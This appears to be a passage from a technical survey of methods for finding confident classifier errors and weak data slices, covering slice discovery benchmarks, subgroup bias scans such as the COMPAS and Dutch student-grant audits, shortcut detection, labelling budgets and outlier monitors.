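Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and MCSD can select three inputs. Three white dogs are each other's nearest neighbours, and the model labels each of them "cat" with confidence 0.95, for a loss of 3 each. Together they score 9 + 6 = 15. Replacing one dog with an unrelated error whose loss is 5 lowers the score to 11 + 2 = 13, so MCSD keeps the three dogs even though the unrelated error has a higher loss.

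### How well the methods find known slices

Testing methods that find weak groups requires models with known weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a subgroup was rare in the training data, a label was correlated with an irrelevant feature, or a subgroup had many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

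The usual measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked inputs in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. Yu and colleagues report these averages, in percent, on the same benchmark.

| Method | Correlated feature | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

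The column for correlated features is closest to the white-dog problem, and there even MCSD's top ten contained on average fewer than five images from the true slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that simply grouping inputs by true label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model on these slices. In the pet example, the group "dogs labelled as cats" would consist almost entirely of white dogs, so a more elaborate method could add little.

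InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of the nine comparisons that Wang and colleagues ran on this benchmark. For photographs with a correlated feature, its precision was 55%, against 45% for Domino. These results don't show that InfEmbed is better than MCSD, because Domino's scores differ between the two papers.

Rankings also change between benchmarks. PlaneSpot came last in the table above, but on SpotCheck, a benchmark of simple artificial images, it found 85% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 64% for Domino. InfEmbed found 91%, but its false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. The reported uncertainty on that 15% is very large.

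Some of the older tests have become too easy. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods, including Domino, with perfect precision on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is whether a bird appears over land or water. On NICO++, which has more varied backgrounds, Domino's precision was 24–27%, and the best methods reached 60–69%.

### Can people use the slices?

Precision at 10 doesn't measure whether a person can tell what is wrong with a slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues left user studies for later work and warned that tools like Domino could give people "a false sense of security". On photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's true name or a synonym for 35–41% of slices, depending on the type of slice. A developer who doesn't already know what a slice contains can't easily tell which descriptions are right.

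InfEmbed explains a slice differently, by listing the training examples that did most to raise the loss on it. One ImageNet slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, and the harmful training images all show a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a tag, stripes or blur to every training X-ray of one age group, but not to the test X-rays. InfEmbed found the resulting errors in all three cases, and about 80% of the harmful examples it listed had the added signal. This is encouraging for blur, which attribution maps are bad at revealing, but a person still has to notice that the listed images are blurred.

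Wrong labels can also make a classifier look inaccurate on a slice. InfEmbed found a group of 139 news articles on which a classifier was 3% accurate. Most were labeled "science and technology", but the classifier predicted "business". Many were about the business affairs of technology companies, so the classifier may have been right.

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues object that a cluster of embeddings often has no clear meaning, so developers don't know what new data to collect. They start with a list of properties that safety experts care about, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the person is hidden. CLIP tags every image with these properties, and a search finds the combinations with the highest error rates.

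Wrong tags can hide a weakness. Suppose a model misses 40% of partly hidden pedestrians and 5% of the others. If only half of the people tagged "partly hidden" really are, the error rate under that tag is 22.5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with the formula

true rate = (e₁ · b − e₀ · (1 − a)) / (a + b − 1)

where e₁ and e₀ are the error rates with and without the tag, a is the share of tagged images that deserve the tag, and b is the share of untagged images that don't. With a = 0.5, b = 0.98 and e₀ = 5.7%, the formula recovers the true 40%. It assumes that the model's errors have nothing to do with CLIP's, which their experiments showed is not always the case. A dark or blurred figure may well confuse both. The list of properties also has to come from someone, so this search can't find a weakness outside it.

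GH-ESD is designed to avoid relying on a fixed list of conditions. A language model proposes them in plain words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", some from general knowledge and some from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a condition, and the system keeps the condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. Zhang and colleagues compared GH-ESD with HiBug2, which searches combinations of simple tags.

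| | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Slices returned | 3,666 | 102 |
| Share that matched a known weakness | 36% | 74% |
| Share of known weaknesses found | 71% | 90% |

At one minute per slice, reading HiBug2's output would take 61 hours and reading GH-ESD's less than two. However, a language model judged the matches, and the benchmark replaced all predictions outside the known weaknesses with correct ones. A real model makes many other errors, which would clutter both lists.

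Developers can also use slices without interpreting them, by giving the affected images more weight in retraining. This raised the average precision of a bicycle detector from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. But a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results after retraining. On CelebA, Domino and a method called FACTS both had a precision at 10 of 90%, but after retraining based on their slices, accuracy on the worst group was 83% for Domino and 60% for FACTS.

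### How many examples a slice needs

Small slices can have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model errs on 5% of inputs overall, and a slice of 20 inputs contains three errors, or 15%. A slice with a true error rate of 5% would contain at least three errors about 8% of the time, so the three errors are weak evidence of a problem.

A common standard for such a test is a false alarm rate of at most 5% and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. To tell a 15% error rate from a 5% one by this standard, the operator needs 52 labelled inputs from the slice and raises an alarm if six or more are errors. If the slice makes up 1% of the data, the operator needs about 5,200 labelled inputs to get 52 from the slice.

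Testing many slices makes this much harder. If an audit tested 3,666 slices of 52 inputs each, all with a true error rate of 5%, about 160 would raise false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0014% per slice. Each slice then needs about 200 inputs, and the model must get at least 26 of them wrong to raise an alarm. If a slice makes up 1% of the data, the audit needs about 20,000 labelled inputs in total.

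The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices an audit reports, which is often what a reviewer cares about. Larger gaps also take fewer inputs to detect. If a model always got white dogs wrong, a handful of them would be enough to notice. But anyone looking for unknown unknowns has to leave out predictions with confidence at or below τ, which makes every slice smaller.

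Using the same labels to choose a slice and to test it also makes the slice's error rate look too high on average, because an algorithm that searches for groups with many errors will find some even in random data. Testing the slice on labels that the search didn't use avoids this bias.

### Scanning subgroups in a table

When the data have named attributes, a program can search all their combinations and allow for the size of the search. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, developed a method called Bias Scan, which looks for the subgroup whose outcomes differ most from the predicted probabilities. A subgroup S gets the score

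score(S) = max over q of [ln q · Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ + q · pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, pᵢ is the predicted probability, and the sums run over the members of S. The factor q multiplies the predicted odds. A score near 0 means that no such change would fit the outcomes much better than the original predictions, and the score grows with both the size of the deviation and the number of people affected.

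Zhang and Neill mention that the scan can also look for unexpected errors. One way is to let yᵢ be 1 for an error and pᵢ be 1 − c(xᵢ), the error rate implied by the confidence. The earlier model made 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.95, getting all 50 white dogs wrong and everything else right. The whole set has exactly the expected 50 errors, so its score is 0. The white dogs alone score 50 · ln 20, or about 150. Only five white dogs, all misclassified, would score about 15.

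The number of possible subgroups makes the search difficult. With four attributes of five values each, a subgroup can include any non-empty set of values for each attribute, which gives 31 choices per attribute and 31⁴ = 923,521 subgroups. Bias Scan changes one attribute at a time while holding the others fixed. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) explains that, because of a mathematical property of the score, the best of the 31 choices is always among five that the program can identify in advance. One pass over the four attributes therefore needs about 20 scores. The scan repeats these passes until the score stops rising. Because a single run can end on a subgroup that scores well but isn't the best, the scan starts again from several random subgroups.

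Bias Scan searches many subgroups, so some could score high by chance. To account for this, it simulates new outcomes from the model's own probabilities, as if those probabilities were correct, and runs the whole search on each simulated dataset. The subgroup found in the real data counts as significant at the 5% level only if its score exceeds the highest score in at least 95% of the simulations.

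Zhang and Neill applied the scan to 6,172 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. After they corrected the predictions for the number of earlier offences, the scan found two more groups. Men under 25 had a predicted reoffending rate of 50% and an actual rate of 60%. Women charged with misdemeanours who had COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 had a predicted rate of 38% and an actual rate of 21%. Those scores follow no obvious pattern, so the exact boundary of the second group is probably partly due to chance.

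The scan found no significant racial bias, although the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS more often wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk. Both results can be true, because predicted risks can match actual rates in every group while false alarm rates differ. Boxer and colleagues built a later version of the scan that compares a protected group with similar people outside it, using several definitions of fairness.

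Averages can hide a classifier's overconfidence. In one subgroup of a credit dataset, the predicted and actual rates of missed payments were both 61%, but the classifier made far more errors there than expected because it was too sure of both its low and its high predictions.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare two datasets instead of predictions and outcomes. Their measure is the largest difference in any subgroup's share:

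MSD(μ, ν) = max over S of |μ(S) − ν(S)|

If women over 60 make up 8% of a census and 2% of the training data, the discrepancy for that subgroup is the difference, 0.06. An auditor can also compare the people a model accepts with those it rejects. An optimisation program finds the subgroup with the largest discrepancy without listing every subgroup. In tests on US census data with up to 14 attributes and more than five billion subgroups, the program nearly always finished within ten minutes. The Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes this search.

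Němeček and colleagues also proved that the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. For d yes-or-no attributes and N samples from each dataset, the true MSD is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

measured MSD + 4 · √((2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

With 10 attributes, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.025, the added margin is 0.14. Keeping the same margin with 20 attributes takes about 18,000 samples, even though the number of subgroups rises from about 59,000 to 3.5 billion.

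The guarantee is much less useful for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population and is entirely missing from the training data has a discrepancy of only 0.01. Reducing the margin to 0.01 with 10 attributes would take almost two million samples. The formula gives a worst case, so estimates may be more accurate in practice, but a low MSD is poor evidence that no small group is missing.

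### The audit of Dutch student grants

Auditors often lack data on the attribute that matters most. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a simple set of rules to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The rules used type of education, age and distance from the parents' address to give more than 350,000 students a risk score. Students with a non-European migration background were investigated unfairly often. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

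In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether clustering could have pointed to this group without data on anyone's background. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the result, "high risk" or not, varies most. It stops when another split would make the clusters too small. It divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The last column comes from national statistics that the clustering didn't use.

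| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The program formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them. The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students from the group known to have been harmed.

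The clustering discovered less than it may seem. It used the same three attributes as DUO's rules, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents got high scores. The link to migration background came from the national statistics. Without them, an auditor would have had to look at a cluster of vocational students and guess what else many of them had in common. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts, which seems right.

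The audit also measured which students got high scores, but not which scores were wrong. DUO had true outcomes only for the 3,179 students it had investigated. A difference in scores between groups can be discriminatory whether or not the scores are accurate, but it can't by itself reveal confident errors.

### Auditing the data itself

Some audits look for rare groups or suspicious patterns before considering any errors. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *Mining the Minoria*, look for groups in tabular data when nobody has recorded the relevant attribute or even knows what it is. Ordinary clustering tends to miss such groups because they have too few members to form a cluster. Their method combines several features into one number per data point and measures how lopsided the resulting distribution is:

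skew = 3 · (mean − median) / standard deviation

A high skew suggests a long tail, and the points in the tail may be a small group. Suppose a table of 100 pets records colour (0 for black, 1 for white) and shape (0 for cat, 1 for dog). Three of the pets are white dogs, and the other 97 are black dogs or white cats. Adding the two features gives 2 for each white dog and 1 for every other animal, so the skew is about 0.53 and the white dogs form the tail. Without them, every animal would have the value 1 and there would be no tail.

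There are infinitely many ways to weight the features. With two features, a geometric algorithm can search all the relevant weightings efficiently. This becomes impractical with many features, so Dehghankar and Asudeh start from the data points with the highest loss instead. Even with two features, the full method needs the model's errors. It can find skew without them, but a distribution can be lopsided for harmless reasons, so the method keeps a tail only if the model does worse there than elsewhere.

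In a dataset of more than 1.4 million crime reports from Chicago, the method identified the north side of the city as under-represented and poorly predicted by a model that estimated whether each crime led to an arrest. The search took about 15 seconds on a sample of 1,000 reports. A person then has to decide whether such a group matters.

ConceptScope does need class labels, but it needs no errors and not even a trained classifier to audit. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's representation of an image down into a small number of active features. Many of these correspond to things people can name, such as sand, a shell or a smile. For each class, ConceptScope then asks whether a concept is part of what defines the class. It hides the concept's part of the image, then shows only that part, and compares CLIP's match with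 the class name:

alignment = ½ · (match for whole image / match without concept + match for concept alone / match for whole image)

The formula is averaged over the images of the class. Suppose a whole picture of a sea turtle has a match of 0.8. Hiding the shell reduces the match to 0.4, and the shell alone gets 0.6, so the shell's alignment is ½ · (2 + 0.75) = 1.38. Hiding the sand reduces the match only to 0.75, and the sand alone gets 0.1, so the sand's alignment is 0.60. Concepts with high alignment count as part of the class, and the rest count as context. A context concept counts as a bias if it is at least one standard deviation stronger in that class than the average context concept.

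In ImageNet, about 75% of the images of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% are underwater. Clustering attribution maps can miss this pattern because a model's reliance on the beach would be normal for the class. ConceptScope flags the beach because it is so common in these images.

A flagged concept is only a possible shortcut. A model trained on these images might recognise turtles by their shells and ignore the sand, and only testing the model can show whether it does. The threshold is also relative to the other concepts in the class, so even a well-balanced class may have a few concepts above it. And since CLIP is used to determine what defines a class, a background that CLIP relies on could be counted as part of the turtle.

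### Groups with no examples

An error-based audit can't find errors on a group that is absent from its data. Wang and colleagues say that InfEmbed can find a kind of error only if the test set contains it, and Zhang and colleagues say much the same about slice discovery in general. If the pet model's test set has the same colours as its training data, slice discovery has no errors to group and a scan for unexpected errors finds none, however many images the test set contains.

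Choi and colleagues argue for inspecting the training data directly. An audit could reveal that every dog is black, which would give a reviewer reason to ask about white ones. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy could go further if the operator had another dataset, such as a register of pets that records species and colour. If 10% of the animals in the register were white dogs and none of those in the training data were, the discrepancy would be at least 0.10. But the comparison works only for attributes that both datasets record. If the register left out colour, the number of dogs would look right and the comparison would not reveal that white ones were missing.

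## Combining local search with whole-dataset audits

An audit can list dozens of suspicious groups, but someone still has to check which ones contain confident errors. Local search confirms errors one at a time but doesn't show how many similar ones the dataset contains, so it makes sense to combine the two. The bandit search by Lakkaraju and colleagues was an early combination, since it sorted the whole pool into groups before requesting any labels. Later methods use an audit to choose which images to check, use a confirmed error to search the whole dataset, or alternate between the two.

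### From an audit to individual images

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, trained classifiers on deliberately biased data and used an audit to rank images by their risk of error. In their face dataset, for example, 90% of the blond people were women and 90% of the others were men, so a hair-colour classifier could use gender as a shortcut.

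Their method compares attribution maps from three networks. One is the classifier under audit (a). Another predicts the same label but learned from data with roughly equal numbers in each group (b). The last predicts the sensitive attribute, here gender (s). The method lays a grid over each map, ranks the squares by their attribution, and measures how well the rankings agree. Write r_ab for the correlation between the rankings of a and b, and so on. Then

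task alignment = (r_ab − r_as · r_bs) / √((1 − r_as²)(1 − r_bs²))

This is a partial correlation, which measures the agreement between a and b after controlling for s. Swapping b and s in the formula gives the shortcut alignment. If r_ab = 0.3, r_as = 0.7 and r_bs = 0.4 for one photograph, the task alignment is 0.03 and the shortcut alignment is 0.66. The classifier relies on much the same areas as the gender network, which accounts for nearly all of its slight agreement with the balanced network.

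The method then works out how much each square contributed to the two alignments, and sorts the resulting patterns into eight "shortcut groups". An image can belong partly to several groups. Using true labels for half of the test set, the researchers calculated an error rate εₖ for each group, and gave every image in the other half a risk score:

risk(x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · εₖ

where πₖ(x) is the share of group k in image x. An image that is 70% in a group with a 40% error rate and 30% in a group with a 5% error rate scores 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295.

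The table shows what percentage of the errors in the second half were among the 20% of images with the highest scores. A random 20% of the images would contain about 20% of the errors. ViT is an image classifier built on the transformer design.

| Dataset and task | Planted shortcut | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 63.5 | 59.3 |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs | Sex | 57.1 | 40.2 |
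| Waterbirds, land or water bird | Background | 48.1 | 73.8 |
| Camelyon17, tumour | Hospital | 43.4 | 46.2 |
| ISIC2019, melanoma | Source of the photograph | 40.2 | 31.5 |

The ViT hair classifier was 87.2% accurate, so it misclassified about 64 of its 500 held-out images. A reviewer who checked the 100 riskiest images would find about 41 of these errors, compared with 13 in a random 100. For ResNet-50 on skin lesions, the weakest case, the figures are 32 and 20.

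The groups can also help a reviewer guess the cause of the errors. In one of the hair groups, the model got nine of the ten most typical images wrong. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed blond people, so a reviewer would quickly think of testing the model on images of blond men.

Ranking the images by low task alignment alone found more errors than the risk score in nine of the ten cases, and it is much simpler because it doesn't need an error rate for each group. A fuller version of the groups, which also used squares where the rankings disagreed, beat this simpler ranking in nine of the ten cases, usually by a small margin. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having the two extra networks.

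Those networks need a lot of labelled data. Each was trained on between 4,742 and 27,814 images labelled for both the class and the sensitive attribute. An operator who had the balanced network could simply check the images on which its prediction differed from the classifier's, but Achara and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't compare their score with ordinary confidence. They counted errors at every confidence level, so some of those errors may be known unknowns.

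The method can only examine an attribute that someone has already named, so Achara and colleagues suggest running slice discovery first to find candidate attributes. The list of risky images also depends on the training run. Two copies of the same classifier, trained separately, shared only 26–53% of their selected images.

### From one error to the whole dataset

Suppose a reviewer has found a few skin photographs, perhaps in an outlier cluster, in which a model relied on a ruler. Pahde and colleagues use such examples to search for the rest:

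1. Label a small set of images as with or without a ruler.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by the network's activations in one layer. Its weights give a direction, h.
3. Score every image by projecting its activations a(x) onto that direction.
4. Check the highest-scoring images that don't have a ruler label, and correct any labels that are wrong.
5. Fit the direction again, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

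The score in step 3 is

bias score(x) = hᵀa(x) = h₁a₁(x) + h₂a₂(x) + …

A direction can combine several neurons. Suppose a ruler activates neurons 1 and 2, while pale skin activates only neuron 1. If the fitted direction is (0.6, 0.8), a ruler photograph with activations (1, 2) scores 2.2, and a pale skin photograph with activations (2, 0) scores 1.2. Ranking by neuron 1 alone would put the pale skin photograph first.

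Pahde and colleagues scored the rankings by average precision. For each image that contains the artifact, they computed the share of artifact images among those ranked at or above it, and they averaged these shares. If the only two artifact images are in positions 1 and 3, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. The table gives the results for one layer of ResNet-50, after its third block.

| Artifact | Direction | Best single neuron |
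|---|---|---|
| Band-aid, skin | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler, skin | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle, skin | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp, endoscopy | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker, X-ray | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Raised brightness, X-ray | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The direction did better for all six artifacts here, but the results depend heavily on the choice of layer. After the fourth block, the best single neuron scored 0.95 for pacemakers, while the direction scored only 0.77. In VGG16, another image network, the direction for pacemakers scored 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one. An operator needs some extra labelled images to choose the layer.

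The rankings also revealed missing labels. Some of the highest-scoring images that weren't labeled as containing a ruler or pacemaker did contain one, and one skin photograph had a barely visible trace of ink from a marker pen. The study doesn't measure how well a direction works when it comes from only a few examples, or how much each round of corrections improves it.

The ranking finds photographs that contain rulers, but a model can classify such a photograph correctly. To find unknown unknowns, the operator still has to get true labels for images that have a high bias score and a confident prediction of the label that the shortcut favours.

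The operator can also use a direction to help correct the model. Pahde and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 with a penalty for using the black-circle direction. Accuracy on photographs with the circle rose from 28% to 76%, while accuracy on clean ones fell only from 87% to 86%. The same correction raised a ViT's accuracy on photographs with the circle only from 27% to 31%.

This kind of search works for rulers because the network's activations represent rulers. If the pet model has discarded shape, the operator would have to fit the direction in another network's features to find white dogs.

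One can also repeat an edit across the dataset and count how often it changes the prediction. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, use one program to divide each image into named parts, such as "rock" or "tree", and another to blur, recolour or replace one part at a time. For each name l, the table counts the changed predictions:

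CoF(l) = number of parts named l whose editing changes the predicted label

This requires no oracle, because it only compares the model's predictions before and after the edit.

One of their networks, which recognised sports and other actions, was 99.4% accurate on its training photographs but only 21.4% accurate on test photographs with different backgrounds. In the training photographs of climbing, edits to rock caused 46.2% of the changed predictions, and edits to trees, the next highest, caused 11.7%. The table therefore pointed to the background shortcut without using the test photographs. But part of the difference may arise because climbing photographs contain a lot of rock, and blurring a large area is more likely to change a prediction than blurring a small one.

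The measured effect of a rare shortcut depends on whether one counts all images or only those that contain the part. Hinns and Martens added a watermark to 10% of the horse photographs in a set of horses and zebras. Removing the watermark changed the prediction in 1.2% of all images, far below the 5.3% for trees. Among images with a detected watermark, removing it changed the prediction 24.5% of the time, the highest rate for any part. But the rates for banners and rocks were 23.8% and 21.7%, so the watermark doesn't clearly stand out even by this measure.

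The general segmentation program has a fixed list of 133 labels that doesn't include "watermark", so the researchers had to use another program and specify watermarks by name. An operator would have to suspect watermarks before counting them, and a single error found by local search could raise that suspicion.

The editing program can make unintended changes. When it replaced the water around rowing boats with grass, the prediction changed for about 70% of the edited parts. But in one picture the program also altered the passengers' faces and added some text, so a changed prediction might have little to do with the water.

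### Repeating the cycle

A corrected model may make different errors, so it can be worth searching again. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini built an iterative search that uses differences between how a model groups images and how people do.

For every prediction with confidence of at least 0.65, their method ranks the other images twice, once by similarity in the network's features and once by similarity between human-written captions. In the pet example, the closest matches for a white dog would be white cats by network features but other dogs by caption. Little overlap between the two rankings suggests an error. In each round, the method takes the 100 images with the least overlap, labels them using their captions, adds them to the training set, and retrains the model.

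The first model could recognise only birds, zebras and trains, but the test photographs also showed aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. It got all of those wrong, and its overall accuracy was 46%. By round ten, accuracy had reached 82%. Errors on the missing classes had fallen from 51% of all predictions to 14%, while errors on the original three had risen from 2.8% to 4.1%. A version that added only images from the missing classes reached 83% by round five, but an operator would have to know which classes were missing to use it.

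The model also became less confident about the errors that remained, so retraining turned some unknown unknowns into known unknowns.

Han and colleagues report that their loop found more unknown unknowns than the bandit and coverage searches for the same number of selected images. Up to about 500 images, retraining on the coverage search's selection produced a better model, probably because that selection was more varied.

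Counting only the selected images leaves out most of the human work. In every round, the loop used five captions for each of about 1,000 test images and took each image's label from the object its captions mentioned most. Anyone with those captions could check every prediction against its label without any ranking. A random sample of 100 images from the first round would also have contained about 54 errors, though not all of them with high confidence.

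A loop can also use artificial images. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, starts with an image generator that has separate controls for factors such as lighting and background. The audit changes several factors at once according to a plan, which can require far fewer images than trying every combination. For each factor, it then computes

F = variation in the average loss between settings of the factor / variation in the loss within each setting

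A high F means the model's loss depends on the factor. The operator generates images to correct the problem, retrains the model and runs the audit again.

A plan with too few images can lead testers to blame the wrong factor. Suppose someone tests the pet model on four images that vary in species, colour and background. The model relies on colour, and its loss is 3 when it is wrong and 0.05 when it is right.

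| Image | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat on grass | Dog | 3 |
| White cat indoors | Cat | 0.05 |
| Black dog indoors | Dog | 0.05 |
| White dog on grass | Cat | 3 |

The average loss is 3 on grass and 0.05 indoors, so the grass seems to be the problem. Colour seems harmless, because the average is 1.525 for both white and black animals. Testing all eight combinations would show that the grass isn't the cause, but the averages for black and white animals would still be equal. The error depends on species and colour together, so analysing one factor at a time can't reveal it.

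Sarkar recommends plans that separate the effect of a single factor from the joint effect of two others. With three factors, this requires all eight images. The paper's own example uses eight images for five factors, which is too few to separate these effects. Sarkar also acknowledges that analysing one factor at a time can miss joint effects.

The same problem may explain an odd result in the first experiment. The model had to recognise simple drawn shapes. In its training data, the horizontal position always matched the shape, and only a few of the 40 possible orientations appeared. The audit detected both problems, but F was only 2.1 for position, against 45.9 for orientation. A model that relies on position is right about one shape and wrong about the others at each position, so its average loss can be similar across positions. This audit used 5,000 images, so it doesn't show that a small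 plan would have been enough.

Sarkar then added 3,000 synthetic images, some with new orientations and others in pairs that differed only in position. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 79.0%. With an extra penalty for representing the two images in a pair differently, accuracy reached only 75.1%, and in the second audit F for position had fallen to 1.0 while F for size had risen from 5.8 to 26.3.

The effect was larger in an experiment with drawn scenes. F for the background fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but F for the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on others. Since F is a ratio, some of the increase may instead have come from less variation in the loss after retraining. Either way, a second audit is worthwhile, because checking only the background would have missed the increase for the camera angle.

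Random images, however, corrected the model better than the targeted ones. The same number of random images from a balanced set raised accuracy on the shapes to 82.4%, and another random sampling method reached 85.1%. Sarkar treats these results as ideal reference points, but anyone whose generator can vary every factor could produce such images without an audit. The audit did help explain why the model failed, though only in terms of factors the generator can control.

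### Dividing 1,000 labels

A hypothetical example shows how the methods could work together. Suppose the pet classifier has made 20,000 confident predictions, of which 400 are wrong. Of these errors, 100 involve white dogs and the other 300 seem to have nothing in common. The operator doesn't know about any of the errors and can buy 1,000 true labels.

The operator spends 400 of them on a random sample. Such a sample contains eight errors on average, two of them white dogs. Eight errors give an estimated error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.9%.

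The operator checks another 300 photographs in an audit. Using features from a general-purpose network, the operator compares the 20,000 photographs with the training data and lists 30 combinations of traits missing from the training data, such as white dogs and dogs in bathtubs. The operator then checks ten photographs of each combination. The model misclassifies all ten white dogs and about four of the other 290 photographs.

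The operator uses the last 300 labels to follow up the confirmed errors. The operator fits a direction to the 12 white dogs found so far, again in the general-purpose features, and labels the 200 photographs that score highest. Suppose these include 70 of the remaining 88 white dogs. The operator then labels the ten closest neighbours of each of ten scattered errors, which uses the other 100 labels, and finds only one or two more errors. This suggests that the scattered errors are isolated.

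| Use of labels | Labels | White dogs found | Other errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 400 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Audit-guided checks | 300 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Follow-up | 300 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 82 | 13.9 |
| All labels on a random sample | 1,000 | 5 | 15.0 |

The combination finds about 96 errors instead of 20, but all of the gain is in errors on white dogs. It finds slightly fewer of the other errors than a purely random sample would. Only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, because the operator used the other 600 labels to look for errors. The random sample is also the only part that can find errors without relying on anyone's choice of features.

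The audit can draw attention to a group that the random sample misses. There is a 13% chance that 400 random labels include no white dogs, and if the pool contained only 20 of them, the chance would be 67%. After the audit, the operator knows that white dogs are a problem but has found only 12 of them. The follow-up shows how far the problem extends by finding another 70, which the operator can correct or use for retraining.

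One part can sometimes make up for a failure in another. If white dogs were missing from the audit's list, the random sample would still have an 87% chance of including at least one, and checking its neighbours would probably reveal the others. The operator should therefore wait for the first results before deciding how to use the last 300 labels. If the errors don't seem to cluster, it would be better to use those labels for a larger random sample.

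### How good is the evidence for combining them?

The gains in the published studies depend heavily on the baseline. The shortcut groups clearly beat random selection, but this doesn't show that they beat a simple ranking by confidence. The direction search was better than single neurons at finding artifacts in most cases, but this is weak evidence of how many errors an operator would find per label. Hinns and Martens show that their tables can expose known shortcuts, but they don't measure how much reviewing time the tables save. The two loops improved their models, but one needed thousands of captions per round and the other did worse than using random synthetic images.

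None of these five studies compares outlier screening, local search and a combination of the two with equal resources. Lakkaraju and colleagues came closer by giving their bandit search and outlier baselines the same labelling budget, but those baselines were too weak to show whether local search works better than outlier screening.

A fair test would give every method the same total budget, including captions, extra networks and reviewing time. It would count only errors above τ, and include random sampling and a ranking by confidence. It should also use errors that nobody planted, since most of these studies created the bias they later looked for. Until someone runs such a test, the main reason to combine the methods is that they can find different errors.

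Some errors would escape all of them. Suppose that 20 of the 300 scattered errors in the budget example come from one model of phone, whose image processing misleads the classifier. If the general-purpose features don't reflect which phone took the picture, the audit can't group these photographs, and their neighbours will be ordinary pictures that the classifier gets right. The random sample has about a 33% chance of including at least one of the 20. Even then, the operator would check its neighbours, find no other errors and conclude that the error was isolated. Using different features for the audit and the follow-up would reduce this risk, as would recording more about each photograph, such as the camera that took it.

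## What a silent outlier alarm proves about safety

Most inputs to a deployed system raise no outlier alarm, and it is tempting to treat them as safe. How much safer they are than the average input depends on how many of the model's errors the monitor catches. Write E for a confident error and A for an alarm. By Bayes' rule,

P(E | no A) = P(E) · P(no A | E) / P(no A)

Suppose a model makes 100,000 confident predictions, 2% of them wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm on 5% of all predictions. The table shows the errors that remain among the 95,000 predictions without an alarm.

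| Share of errors that raise an alarm | Errors without an alarm | Error rate without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (alarms unrelated to errors) | 1,900 | 2.00% |
| 12% | 1,760 | 1.85% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.05% |
| 90% | 200 | 0.21% |

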